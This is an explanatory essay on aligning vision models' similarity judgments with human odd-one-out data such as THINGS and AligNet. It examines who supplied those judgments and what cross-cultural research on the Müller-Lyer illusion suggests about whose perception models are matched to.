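# Whose perception? Cultural and individual differences as a problem for models aligned to human judgments

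## What does it mean to match a model to human perception?

Representational alignment is the degree to which two information-processing systems, such as a person and a computer program, internally organize the same things in the same way. Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers all study it, often unaware of one another's work, as Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues complain in their survey of the three fields, *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (2023). The underlying question is old. John Locke wondered whether two people who look at the same colour have the same experience, and psychologists have long asked whether people from different cultures, or children and adults, represent the world alike.

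Some researchers only measure how well a neural network agrees with people. Others try to increase that agreement by adjusting the network until things that people find similar lie close together in its internal representations. This requires a human reference, a set of human judgments that the model has to match. A model adjusted in this way is called a human-aligned model. "Alignment" here concerns only which things the model treats as alike, whereas in discussions of AI the word usually concerns a system's goals or values.

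### How a model picks the odd one out

A neural network for images turns each picture into a list of numbers, usually hundreds of them, called the picture's representation. The numbers work like coordinates, so each picture becomes a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of two sheep, whose points lie close together, and a sheep and a cake, whose points lie far apart. The network learns to assign these numbers while training on some other task, such as naming the object in a photograph.

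A program measures how alike two pictures are for the model by comparing their lists of numbers. The simplest comparison is the dot product, which multiplies the first number in one list by the first number in the other, the second by the second and so on, then adds up the results. In a toy model with only two numbers per item, cow might be (1, 0), chicken (0.7, 0.5) and grass (0.5, −0.1). The similarity is then 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.7 for cow and chicken, 0.5 for cow and grass, and 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.3 for chicken and grass.

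Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of both lists, so only the direction of a point from the origin counts. The choice of measure can matter. In the toy model, the cosine is about 0.81 for cow and chicken but 0.98 for cow and grass, because grass lies in nearly the same direction as cow, only closer to the origin. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) uses cosine to score unmodified models because it nearly always fitted human answers at least as well as the dot product. For training, the paper uses the dot product, as does the rest of this example.

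Human judgments for the comparison usually come from the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. This choice also shows which pair the person finds most alike. Unlike a rating from one to ten, the task doesn't require people to agree on what a seven means, or to put a number on similarity at all. For a model, the pair with the highest similarity counts as the most alike, and the remaining item is the odd one out. If the three pairs have similarities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the odd one out is the item that isn't in the 0.7 pair.

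That gives an answer but no degree of confidence, and training needs one. A formula called the softmax supplies it. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each similarity and divides each result by the sum of all three. For cow and chicken:

e^0.7 / (e^0.7 + e^0.5 + e^0.3) = 2.01 / 5.01 ≈ 0.40

So the model gives a probability of about 40 percent that a person will judge cow and chicken the most alike, 33 percent for cow and grass, and 27 percent for chicken and grass. These figures depend on the scale of the similarities. Many versions of the formula first divide the similarities by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1 instead of 1, the model would give cow and chicken 87 percent.

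Now a person answers. The training procedure computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's answer. If the person picks grass as the odd one out, the loss is 0.91. If the person picks chicken, pairing the cow with the grass, the loss is 1.11, because the model had thought that answer less likely. The procedure then changes the similarities in whatever direction lowers the loss. The chosen pair moves up in proportion to how far its probability fell short of 100 percent, and each other pair moves down in proportion to its own probability. After one fairly large step (a step size of 0.5, with the similarities treated as directly adjustable), the percentages look like this:

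| | Cow and chicken | Cow and grass | Chicken and grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 33 | 27 |
| After a person picks grass as the odd one out | 51 | 26 | 22 |
| After a person picks chicken as the odd one out | 32 | 45 | 23 |

One answer from one person has been enough to turn the model's odd one out from grass into chicken.

Real training takes much smaller steps and changes many similarities at once. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues left the network unchanged and learned a matrix, a table of numbers that stretches and turns the whole space of points, to make the human answers as probable as possible. Because the same matrix acts on every picture, an answer about cows also shifts the points for horses, tractors and photographs that nobody has judged. A matrix learned from one collection of human judgments brought models closer to people on two other collections. This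 carryover makes the method attractive, but it also means that any habit of judgment peculiar to the people who answered can spread just as widely.

One refinement is to train on probabilities instead of single answers. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. Their method, AligNet, uses a modest number of human answers to generate millions of artificial ones. They estimated how likely people were to choose each of the three pairs, so that the model would also learn where people are unsure. With either kind of training, if 60 people in 100 pick grass and 40 pick chicken, the loss on that triplet is lowest when the model gives those answers probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. These percentages describe the group but may not describe any individual in it, since each of the 100 people might give the same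 answer every time.

### The noise ceiling

No model can match every human judgment, because people disagree with each other and with themselves. The best score that any model could reach on a set of judgments is called the noise ceiling. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) calculates it for THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out answers about photographs of objects. Many people judged the same 1,000 triplets of photographs, and the ceiling is the share who gave the most popular answer, averaged over the triplets.

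Suppose that 25 people judge cow, chicken and grass, and that 17 pick grass, 6 pick chicken and 2 pick the cow. A model that can give only one answer does best by picking grass, which agrees with 17 of the 25 people, or 68 percent. In the real data, the best possible score averaged between 67.7 and 68.9 percent over three sets of triplets. Hebart and colleagues point out that these figures run slightly high, because the calculation always takes whichever answer won in the sample. Guessing scores 33 percent. The model that Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues trained directly on THINGS answers scored 61.7 percent. They used a ceiling of 66.67 percent, so the model covered about 85 percent of the distance from guessing to the best possible score.

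"Noise" is a slightly misleading word for this disagreement. Some of it is noise in the ordinary sense, as when a person's attention slips or two answers seem equally good and the person picks either. But when Hebart and colleagues showed people the same triplet twice, they gave the same answer 86 percent of the time. Memory may have helped, since only 16 to 20 other triplets came in between, so the figure is an upper bound. Still, the gap between 68 and 86 percent suggests that part of the disagreement that sets the ceiling is steady difference between people.

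Some figures called ceilings are not true upper limits. For a newer set of triplets, judged by 473 people, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the AligNet paper, held out one person at a time and counted how often that person agreed with the majority of the others. On triplets of broadly different things, people agreed with the majority 61.92 percent of the time, while the adjusted models scored between 65.70 and 68.56 percent. The models were also scored against the majority answer, and a model trained on pooled answers can agree with the majority more often than a typical person does, so the higher scores do not make the models more human than people.

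The same idea applies to scores based on the full distribution of human answers. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) sets the limit for models at the mismatch between two independent groups of people who labelled the same images. A model that matches one group as closely as the other group does has little room left to improve.

### Why researchers do it

The most practical reason to match a model to human perception is that models with human-like representations often cope better with new material. Lampinen and Greff give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat, because their representations give too much weight to background colour and texture. For a similar reason, one standard image classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits. Adjusting it to match human judgments moved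 them towards the other animals. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tested whether this kind of adjustment helped models learn a category from a single labelled picture, and found an improvement in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because they are hard for models and easier for people.

More agreement is not always better, though. The survey by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues cites a 2023 result in which models learned well from few examples when their representations were either very close to those of humans or very far from them, while models in between did worse.

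A second reason is that people find it easier to anticipate a system that fails where they would, and two equally accurate models can fail on quite different pictures. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports that vision transformers, a common type of image network, can reach high accuracy while making errors unlike human ones, and that no model comes near the level at which people agree with each other. Even people agree only modestly about which pictures they get right and wrong, with two people scoring about 0.39 on one widely used set of distorted images, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

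The most ambitious reason to match a model to human perception is the hope that it will then learn what people mean to teach it. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky, Ho and colleagues, 2023) argues that what people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation. It shows that a program that infers a person's goals from their behaviour can make systematic mistakes if it ignores the possibility that the person divides up the world differently. Similarly, a model that groups lizards with leaves, and learns from a few examples about dogs and horses that it should not hurt animals, may not apply the lesson to lizards. With human-like concepts, it would have a better chance of generalizing its training as people intended. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) gives some experimental support, reporting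 that models with more human-like representations learned human values more safely and from less data. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that there is one set of human concepts for models to share.

### Which human?

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues list among the limitations of their work that human representations "may vary systematically across individuals, cultures and so on." This is a particular concern in psychology, where most of the data come from people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, a label Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan introduced in *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010). They cite a count of studies in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 68 percent of participants came from the United States and 96 percent from Western industrialized countries, home to about 12 percent of the world's population. Their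 review found that WEIRD people are frequently outliers. They argue that researchers cannot tell what is universal from a sample this narrow, though they expect human minds to have large similarities and take no position on whether culture, environment or genes produce the differences.

The odd-one-out question also has no correct answer, a problem that would remain even with a perfect sample of humanity. The people who judged the THINGS photographs received no instructions about what makes something the odd one out, and reasonable people can use different criteria. In a later experiment, *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, researchers told separate groups to judge the same 190 objects by how they look, what they are for, or where one would find them, then built a separate map of the objects from each group's answers.

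Even without instructions, context can change which item people judge to be the odd one out. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give the example of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. When a picture of a deer accompanies the three, people pick the canoe. A model that ignored the deer picked the dog, a defensible choice since the other two are vehicles. Letting the accompanying picture reweight the similarities raised accuracy by up to 15 percent.

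"People perceive things differently" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others. Sometimes people misjudge something that can be measured. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrow-like fins at their ends point inwards on one line and outwards on the other. An experimenter can vary the lengths until the lines look equal to an observer. The physical difference that remains at this point of subjective equality measures how strongly the illusion affects that observer. Two populations may differ in this, but the lines can still be measured with a ruler, and an engineer who wants a model to judge length can use those measurements instead of human judgments.

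In other cases, people can perceive the same thing in different but equally valid ways. A wire-frame drawing of a cube can look like a cube seen from above or one seen from below. Both fit the lines on the page, so an observer who sees only one of them has made no mistake. People differ in which one they see first and how easily they then see the other. A model trained to give the most common report would leave out the other valid interpretation.

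Judgments of similarity leave the most room for people to differ. A cow can be paired with a chicken because both are animals, or with grass because cows eat it. Psychologists have used this triplet to compare cultures, with differing results. Measuring the cow or inspecting the pictures more closely can't establish which pairing is right. People's judgments are the only standard the model has in this case, so changing who supplies them changes what counts as a correct answer.

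## Who supplied the judgments that models are matched to?

The human answers behind AligNet came from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through an online platform. For THINGS, Hebart and colleagues collected 5,517,400 odd-one-out choices from 14,025 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They discarded about 15 percent of the choices because the workers seemed careless, which left 4,699,160 choices from 12,340 workers.

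### The THINGS workers

Each task consisted of 20 triplets and paid $0.10. Half of all choices took less than 2.8 seconds. At that pace, with the half-second pause between triplets, the pay works out to about $5.40 an hour. After each task, workers could report their gender and ethnicity. The researchers added a question about age only after about the first 1.46 million choices.

Of the remaining workers, 6,619 were women, 4,400 were men, 56 chose another category and 1,065 gave no gender. (These figures add up to 12,140, which is 200 short of the number of remaining workers.) The mean age was 36.7, but 5,170 workers gave no age. Hebart and colleagues name no country in their description of the workers. They also do not report the workers' answers to the question about ethnicity, or anything about first language or education.

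Most of the THINGS workers probably lived in the United States, but the evidence is indirect. Many of the researchers worked at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland, and the objects have American English names. A later study from some of the same circle of researchers, *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* (Bockes, Hebart and Lingnau, 2025), gave the odd-one-out task to 6,036 Mechanical Turk workers and restricted its sample to the United States. THINGS probably had the same restriction, but this isn't established.

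American users of the platform are not a random sample of Americans either. *The development and testing of the TTU food cue reactivity image bank* describes them as similar to the general US population, except that they are younger, more educated and more likely to be White or Asian.

The workers also contributed less evenly than their number suggests. They made about 380 choices each on average, but they could do as many tasks as they liked. Someone who completed 100 tasks has 100 times as much influence on the human reference as someone who completed one. If a small group supplied a large share of the answers, the reference mostly describes that group.

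Hebart and colleagues threw out the answers of workers who were too fast in at least five tasks, meaning that more than a quarter of the responses took under 0.8 seconds and more than half took under 1.1 seconds. They also removed workers whose responses were unusually repetitive over 200 or more trials, and workers who had given more than three different ages. They set some of these criteria in advance and adjusted others to balance the quality of the data against the amount lost.

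None of the rules compares a worker's answers with the majority's. A worker who always matched objects by colour would have passed, because the photographs appeared in random positions and the worker would have clicked all over the screen. The rules mainly catch workers who click without looking, though they may also catch some who look and decide quickly.

Rules that exclude quick or repetitive answers may not catch all kinds of people equally often. Bockes and colleagues used similar but stricter rules and kept only 62 percent of their choices. Their counts of men and women before and after this step show that 69 percent of the women stayed in the sample but only 61 percent of the men, so the rules raised the proportion of women. If quick or repetitive answering also varies with age, education or country, such rules would shift those proportions too, and nobody could detect the shift in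 a dataset that doesn't record these characteristics.

### A list of objects with American names

The workers judged 1,854 kinds of object, such as aardvarks and zucchini. The list is limited to things that people can picture and name with a concrete noun in American English. Hebart and colleagues acknowledge that this choice may bias the results. An object that is common elsewhere but has no everyday American name was unlikely to be included.

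The list affects both which objects a model learns about and how people judge them. In the odd-one-out task, the third object helps to determine how people see the other two. The first report on these judgments, *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019), gives the example of a tomato. People might pair it with milk if the third object is a table, since tomatoes and milk are both food, but perhaps not if the third object is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks.

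The overall similarity of two objects therefore depends on what else is on the list. Suppose people pair tomato and milk 90 percent of the time when the third object isn't food and 30 percent of the time when it is. If a tenth of the objects on the list are foods, people pair tomato and milk 84 percent of the time overall. If three tenths are foods, they do so 72 percent of the time, even though they judge each set of three objects the same way as before.

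This experiment used one photograph for each kind of object, and workers saw no captions. Someone who didn't recognize an object could only judge it by its appearance, so their answers would look as if they cared more about shape and colour than about what things are for. A researcher who showed the same pictures to people in another country might mistake unfamiliarity with the objects for a different way of seeing similarity.

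Some evidence suggests that the selection of objects affects the models. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared several ways of adjusting models, and their full method, AligNet, clearly brought the models closer to human ratings of animals and cars. For fruits, furniture and vegetables, the choice of method made no apparent difference. They suggest that this is because THINGS has more objects related to animals and cars, but they did not test the explanation, for instance by removing some of the animals and training again.

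There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three objects from 1,854, so the workers' 4.7 million choices covered fewer than one in 200 of them. Any two objects appeared together about eight times on average, usually with a different third object each time. A group that supplied 5 percent of the choices would have judged a given pair 0.4 times on average, so it would never have judged most pairs.

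To fill the gaps, researchers use Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE). It gives each object a list of non-negative numbers and adjusts them until the softmax formula predicts the workers' choices as well as possible. A penalty pushes most of the numbers to zero. People can usually interpret the remaining dimensions, such as how colourful an object is or how closely it relates to animals. The first 1.46 million choices yielded 49 dimensions, and the full collection yielded 66.

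Other researchers can download this map and use it without looking at a single worker's answer. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) uses the map this way to score language models and calls it "a ground-truth human semantic space". *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses the same method to produce a target for models that handle both images and text. Its title and its description of the dimensions refer to human cognition in general. Such a map summarizes its raters' answers well, but the method cannot show whether other people would have answered the same way.

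### Other datasets, other people

THINGS is unusually large. Before crowdsourcing, psychologists often collected similarity judgments from a few people in a laboratory. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* compares networks with the averaged judgments of 16 volunteers, who judged 92 images of objects. The volunteers' mean age was 28, and 12 of them were women.

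Researchers also compare models with brain activity, and there the samples are smaller still. The brain recordings that accompany THINGS come from three people in an MRI scanner and four others recorded with magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The two groups' mean ages were 25 and 23. Hebart and colleagues defend these small samples by arguing that each person saw thousands of pictures and counts as a separate replication. That is reasonable for studying features of vision that nearly everyone shares, but agreement among three or four young adults at one institute can't show which features those are.

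Several newer datasets apply the odd-one-out task to other stimuli. *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports over 1.8 million judgments of photographs of materials. Bockes and colleagues used one-second videos of human actions, such as bicycling or slicing, and derived 28 dimensions from American workers' choices. They also asked 21 people at the University of Regensburg in Germany to rate 20 of the videos on these dimensions. The similarities between videos based on the German ratings correlated at 0.78 with those based on the American choices.

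This is one of the few cases in which people in a second country checked a reference from the first, and the result is encouraging but limited. The German participants used dimensions that the researchers had given them, with example videos along each scale. People can understand a scale running from "very typical" to "not typical" of sport and still give little weight to sport when they decide for themselves which actions are alike. The test was also a mild one because both countries are wealthy and Western.

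For *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, 695 undergraduates at the University of Sydney judged 190 of the THINGS objects for course credit. The researchers recorded only that they were over 18. Before starting, students saw worked examples with a correct answer. Those judging where objects belong learned to pair a chick with a tractor, since both could be on a farm, and to ignore that a chick and a parrot are both birds. The results reflect this training as well as the students' own habits, so they would be a poor reference for what people find similar without instruction.

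In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) try to collect similarity judgments from a wider range of people. They object that many existing tests treat agreement among small groups of experts as representative of everyone's understanding. Visitors to their website see two pairs of words or pictures and choose the pair that is more similar. In its first release, 115 adults recruited through social media posts made 25 comparisons each. To protect privacy, the website stored their choices and response times but no personal details. The sample may well be more varied than a panel of experts, but the data can't show whether it is, or whether different groups of visitors disagreed.

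| Dataset | People | Recruitment | Reported background |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS choices (Hebart and colleagues) | 12,340 | Mechanical Turk, no country named | Gender; age for 7,170 |
| THINGS brain recordings (Hebart and colleagues) | 3 and 4 | Healthy volunteers, National Institutes of Health | Gender and age |
| 92 object images | 16 | Healthy volunteers, Maastricht University ethics approval | Gender and age |
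| Action videos (Bockes and colleagues) | 3,905 after exclusions | Mechanical Turk, United States only | Gender and age; no data on race or ethnicity |
| 190 THINGS objects | 695 | University of Sydney undergraduates | Over 18 |
| Aligned Machine (Li and colleagues) | 115 | Social media posts | Over 18 |
| Levels (Muttenthaler and colleagues) | 473 after exclusions | Prolific, fluent English speakers | Gender and age |

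The last dataset in the table, Levels, is the one that Muttenthaler and colleagues collected to test AligNet.

### How AligNet multiplies the judgments

The teacher in Muttenthaler and colleagues' AligNet is SigLIP-So400m, a large existing network trained on millions of images with accompanying text. It turns each picture into 1,152 numbers. Before any adjustment, it picks the same odd one out as the THINGS workers 44.24 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

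The researchers leave the network as it is and learn a transformation of its output, consisting of a matrix with about 1.3 million entries and a constant shift. The transformation tries to reproduce how likely people are to choose each pair. The researchers have to estimate these probabilities, because most triplets in THINGS have only one answer. A statistical model of all the choices gives each object a position and an uncertainty about that position. The researchers draw 50 versions of the positions from this model, calculate the three probabilities for each version and average them. A probability of 60 percent is therefore an estimate based partly on what other workers chose when they saw other objects, and does not mean that 60 workers in 100 chose that pair.

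A penalty keeps the transformation close to a simple rescaling, so the teacher doesn't lose fine distinctions it already makes, such as those between dog breeds. The adjusted teacher is the model that scored 61.7 percent, close to the noise ceiling.

The teacher then processes about 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for training image networks. A clustering program groups pictures that lie close together in the transformed space. To make a new triplet, the researchers take two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher assigns a probability to each pair. They make ten million triplets this way, and found that using more brought no further benefit.

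In the last step, other networks, called students, learn to give the same probabilities as the teacher. This time the training changes the networks themselves, with another penalty for moving too far from their original settings. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained seven students, which differed in size, original training data and original task.

The ten million synthetic triplets are only about twice as many as the human ones, but they cover far more pictures. The workers judged 1,854 photographs, and the teacher extends their judgments to nearly 700 times as many. No person judged any of the new triplets, so they add no new people to the sample.

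A tendency that most of the workers share carries over to new pictures, but one worker's odd answer about a particular lamp has almost no effect on a matrix fitted to millions of other choices.

Suppose the workers pair an animal with another animal rather than with its food 60 percent of the time, and people elsewhere would do so only 40 percent of the time. If one in a hundred synthetic triplets offers this kind of choice, the students are trained on 100,000 examples of the workers' preference and none of the alternative.

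The clustering can strengthen this tendency. If the transformed space puts cows and chickens in one cluster and grass in another, the program will produce many triplets with two animals and a plant, and fewer in which a cow and a meadow are the pair from the same cluster. The teacher therefore influences both which triplets the students are trained on and which answers they are trained to give. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that the human-like structure enters at both stages, which is an advantage for their purposes.

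### What the students gained

AligNet training raised the students' scores on the THINGS triplets from a range of 34.84 to 51.24 percent to a range of 59.44 to 62.54 percent. The models also came closer to people who had done quite different tasks, such as arranging pictures on a screen so that similar ones lie close together. For a standard classifier called ViT-B, the correlation with the average arrangement rose from 0.06 to 0.75 in one such dataset and from 0.05 to 0.66 in another. This is good evidence that the THINGS answers reflect more than the peculiarities of one task.

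Some or all of the students' gain might come from copying a stronger network rather than from the human judgments. To measure how much, Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained students to imitate the teacher without its adjustment to THINGS. The scores below are the percentage of Levels triplets made up of three broadly different things on which a model agreed with the majority of raters.

| Student | Original | After copying the unadjusted teacher | After AligNet |
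|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.10 | 56.15 | 67.72 |
| ViT-L, a larger classifier | 35.45 | 57.75 | 68.60 |
| SigLIP ViT-B, trained on images with text | 46.88 | 51.72 | 68.47 |
| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 57.38 | 49.37 | 68.56 |

For the two classifiers, more than half of the improvement came from copying the unadjusted teacher. For SigLIP ViT-B, most of it depended on the adjustment to THINGS, and DINOv2 got worse without that adjustment. So the crowdworkers' answers matter, though for some models they account for less than half of the gain. The unadjusted teacher also reflects human influence, because it learned from text that people had attached to images. Those people are even harder to trace than the THINGS workers.

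Gains on the other Levels triplets were smaller. When all three pictures came from the same category, the adjusted models scored between 58.93 and 62.92 percent, and one model didn't improve. When two pictures showed the same kind of thing and the third didn't, several models had done well before adjustment, and all of them scored between 93.09 and 94.24 percent afterward.

The adjusted models' uncertainty also matched people's more closely. Raters took longer over some triplets, which suggests that they found those harder. On triplets of broadly different things, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and these response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 for the original models and around 0.5 after AligNet training.

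This also made the students much more alike. The gap between the best and the worst on THINGS shrank from 16 percentage points to 3. Previously, an engineer could check one model's judgment of whether two pictures are similar against that of a model with a different training history. If both models have since learned from the same teacher, their agreement is weak evidence that people outside the THINGS sample would agree too.

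### Could the Levels raters reveal a cultural skew?

The Levels judgments come from new people looking at new pictures, so they are a fair test of whether AligNet works beyond THINGS. Muttenthaler and colleagues recruited 508 people through Prolific, another online platform, and kept 473, including 202 women and 269 men. Participants had to be 18 to 50 years old, fluent in English and free of colour blindness, with an approval rate of at least 95 percent for previous work on the platform. They earned £7.70 for about 45 minutes, plus a small bonus. The researchers report participants' gender and age, but not their country or ethnicity.

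The raters also had to pass an attention check. Their 330 trials included 16 more triplets on which everyone in a pilot study had given the same answer, and raters who answered differently on more than a tenth of these were excluded. Each of these triplets contained two pictures of the same kind of thing, so most of the people who failed were probably not paying attention. Still, unlike the rules used for THINGS, this one removes people for disagreeing with others. It excluded 19 people, 16 of them men.

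Five people judged each Levels triplet, and a model scores a point if it matches the majority. If four fifths of the raters came from a population that pairs the cow with the chicken, and one fifth from a population that pairs it with the grass, the second group would be the majority on only about 6 percent of such triplets. A model that always pairs the cow with the chicken would therefore score about 94 percent, even though it disagrees with every answer from the second group. If nobody recorded which raters belong to which group, the remaining 6 percent would look like ordinary noise.

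In a further experiment, Muttenthaler and colleagues asked people to judge cases where an AligNet model and a comparison model without the human adjustment gave different answers. Every participant agreed with the AligNet model more often. The adjustment is therefore unlikely to improve the match to the average person while worsening it for many individuals of the kind who took part. But the experiment only compared a model adjusted to THINGS with one that had no such adjustment. Someone whose sense of similarity differs from that of the THINGS workers could easily prefer the adjusted model and still be better served by one adjusted to people more like themselves.

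## Does the Müller-Lyer illusion depend on where a person grew up?

The most famous evidence that people in different societies see differently comes from the Müller-Lyer illusion, which the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described in 1889. The fins on one of the two equal lines fold back alongside it and form ordinary arrowheads. On the other line they open away from it, so each end looks like the letter Y. The line with the open fins looks longer. (Some writers say that the open fins point inward and others that they point outward, so it is safer to go by the shape.)

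People who have measured the lines and know they are equal still see one as longer. In the 1980s the philosopher Jerry Fodor took this as evidence that vision is largely independent of a person's beliefs. Other researchers have instead used the figure to argue that even basic features of vision depend on the society a person grows up in. If people in some societies really don't see the illusion, a model that learns to judge length from Americans' judgments will learn a mistake that those people don't make.

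### From the Torres Strait to Evanston, Illinois

*Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) retells the history of this research before arguing against its best-known conclusion. The research began with the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers, who in 1901 published measurements of the illusion from Murray Island, in the Torres Strait between Australia and New Guinea. People moved a slide until the two lines looked equal. All the islanders saw the illusion, though less strongly than English adults did. Rivers suspected that this was because the islanders approached the task differently, not because their surroundings had changed their vision.

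In 1905 he reported results from southern India, where he had used a better instrument. The Toda, who herded animals, showed a weaker illusion than the English. The Urali and Sholaga, who lived in the jungle, showed the strongest illusion of any group he tested.

In *The Influence of Culture on Visual Perception*, Segall, Campbell and Herskovits (1968) summarize a much larger study they first reported in 1963. Over six years, they and a team of fieldworkers tested 1,878 people in 16 groups, two of them American. Each person saw 12 Müller-Lyer drawings, one at a time, and said which of the two lines was longer. The difference in length varied between drawings. The score was the number of times the person chose the line that the illusion makes look longer. To avoid misunderstandings, the researchers printed the lines in red, left a gap between them and the fins, and began with a short comprehension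 test.

The American and European groups gave significantly more answers consistent with the illusion than the non-Western groups. San hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari and workers in South African gold mines saw hardly any illusion. According to Book Excerptise, a website of textbook extracts, the lines looked equal to them when the arrowhead line was only about 1 percent longer.

Segall and his co-authors explained the pattern with the carpentered-world hypothesis. They argued that people who grow up among rectangular buildings and furniture learn to interpret certain angles as corners, and that this habit produces or strengthens the illusion. The psychologist Richard Gregory had proposed how it might work. In the far corner of a room, the edges of the ceiling and floor spread out from the ends of the vertical edge, like open fins. At the near corner of a building, the edges of the roof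 and base run back from it, like arrowheads. If two vertical edges take up the same space in the eye's image, the more distant one must be longer. The visual system therefore enlarges the line that looks like the corner of a room, a correction that helps in a real room but causes an error when both lines are on a flat page.

Gregory cited as evidence that the Zulu, who he believed lived in a world of round huts, did not seem to experience such illusions. He also cited a man who had been blind since infancy, gained his sight fifty years later, and seemed mostly unaffected by them.

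Even if this explanation is correct, culture affects vision only indirectly. Cognition and Culture's *Culture and Perception, part II* points out that the influence would come from buildings, not from a society's beliefs and values. Nationality would then be a poor guide to how strongly someone sees the illusion, since two people from the same country can grow up in very different surroundings.

Segall and his co-authors gave most weight to a contrast with the horizontal-vertical illusion, in which an upright line looks longer than a level line of the same length. On this illusion, the American and European groups scored relatively low, and many non-Western groups scored significantly higher. The researchers had predicted that people who live on open plains would be the most susceptible, because a long stretch of ground often takes up only a short vertical distance in the image on the retina.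 The results fitted this prediction with a few exceptions.

The contrast rules out some simple explanations. If people in the non-Western groups had just been more careful judges of length, they should have had lower scores on both illusions. Random answering is harder to rule out, because it lowers high scores and raises low ones. The comprehension test and a later check of each person's answers for consistency should have caught some of it.

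McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability*, used the study to argue against Fodor. They argued that although knowledge can't immediately dispel the illusion, years of growing up in a certain environment may determine whether a person sees it. They thought that most people in human history probably did not see it. In 2010 Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan made the study the leading example in the paper that introduced the term WEIRD, and called the illusion "a kind of culturally evolved by-product."

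### Fish, trees and fingertips

Amir and Firestone call this view the cultural byproduct hypothesis. It holds that people acquire the illusion by growing up seeing something found only in certain cultures, so people who see the illusion are the exception. Carpentry is the usual candidate, but perspective in pictures would also count. Amir and Firestone think the hypothesis is almost certainly false, and most of their evidence comes from outside cross-cultural psychology.

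Guppies appear to see the illusion. Santacà and Agrillo trained guppies to expect food at the longer of two lines, then showed them Müller-Lyer lines of equal length. The fish swam to the one with open fins. They had grown up in a tank with gravel, plants and transparent walls, and had seen its corners only from the inside, if they noticed them at all. Yet they also responded as the illusion predicts when only one line had fins, whether those fins were open or closed. Experiments have found similar behaviour in pigeons, parakeets, horses, capuchin monkeys and bearded dragons.

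A grey parrot named Alex had learned to name the colour of the bigger or smaller of two objects, so he could answer questions about the figure. According to an abstract on Philosophy of Brains' *In Perception …*, he reported the usual illusion in 32 of 50 tests in which people would see it, and the reverse only twice. His results are weaker evidence against the carpentry explanation than the guppies' are, because he had presumably spent a lot of time indoors.

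A study of British pet dogs found no sign of the illusion, although these dogs lived in houses full of corners. Animals that do show it might also make the same mistake through a different process from people. But because guppies show the illusion, it is hard to maintain that a visual system needs exposure to buildings to produce it.

The regularity that Gregory found in rooms may also exist in nature. Howe and Purves scanned outdoor scenes of grass, trees and gentle slopes with a laser that measured the distance to every point. They searched the images for places where the lines of the Müller-Lyer figure would fit, and looked up the real size of whatever was there. Lines with open fins tended to come from physically longer things than lines with arrowheads. Adding scenes with buildings did not strengthen this tendency. People in nearly all the places Segall's team visited could see hills,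 grass or trees, so they had the same information as people in Evanston.

Henrich, Blasi and colleagues (2022), in *A Cultural Species and its Cognitive Phenotypes*, cite this finding as evidence that the mind calibrates itself, through learning, to the patterns it encounters. Amir and Firestone reply that evolution could have calibrated it long ago. The scenes are compatible with both accounts, but they make it difficult to explain why people in one society would see the illusion and people in another would not, because both accounts apply to nearly everyone.

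The illusion doesn't need straight lines either. Müller-Lyer himself found that curves could replace the fins, and it also works with groups of dots, or with faces turned toward or away from each other. Amir and Firestone take this as evidence against any explanation based on sharp corners. This is their least decisive argument, because a habit that people learned from corners might carry over to similar shapes. They point out that the hypothesis oddly predicts that people in some societies would not misjudge the distance between two faces, but they report no test of it.

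Their evidence from touch is stronger. In 1992 Suzuki and Arashida embossed the figure on braille paper. Blindfolded people traced it with a finger and said which central line felt longer. The two lines felt equal when the one with arrowheads was 1.3 times as long as the other. The ratio by eye was 1.28, and the difference was not statistically significant. The similarity could be a coincidence, but a later study found that people more susceptible to the illusion by eye also tend to be more susceptible by touch. Gregory's explanation can't account for the illusion by touch, because a finger doesn't receive a flat image of a distant corner.

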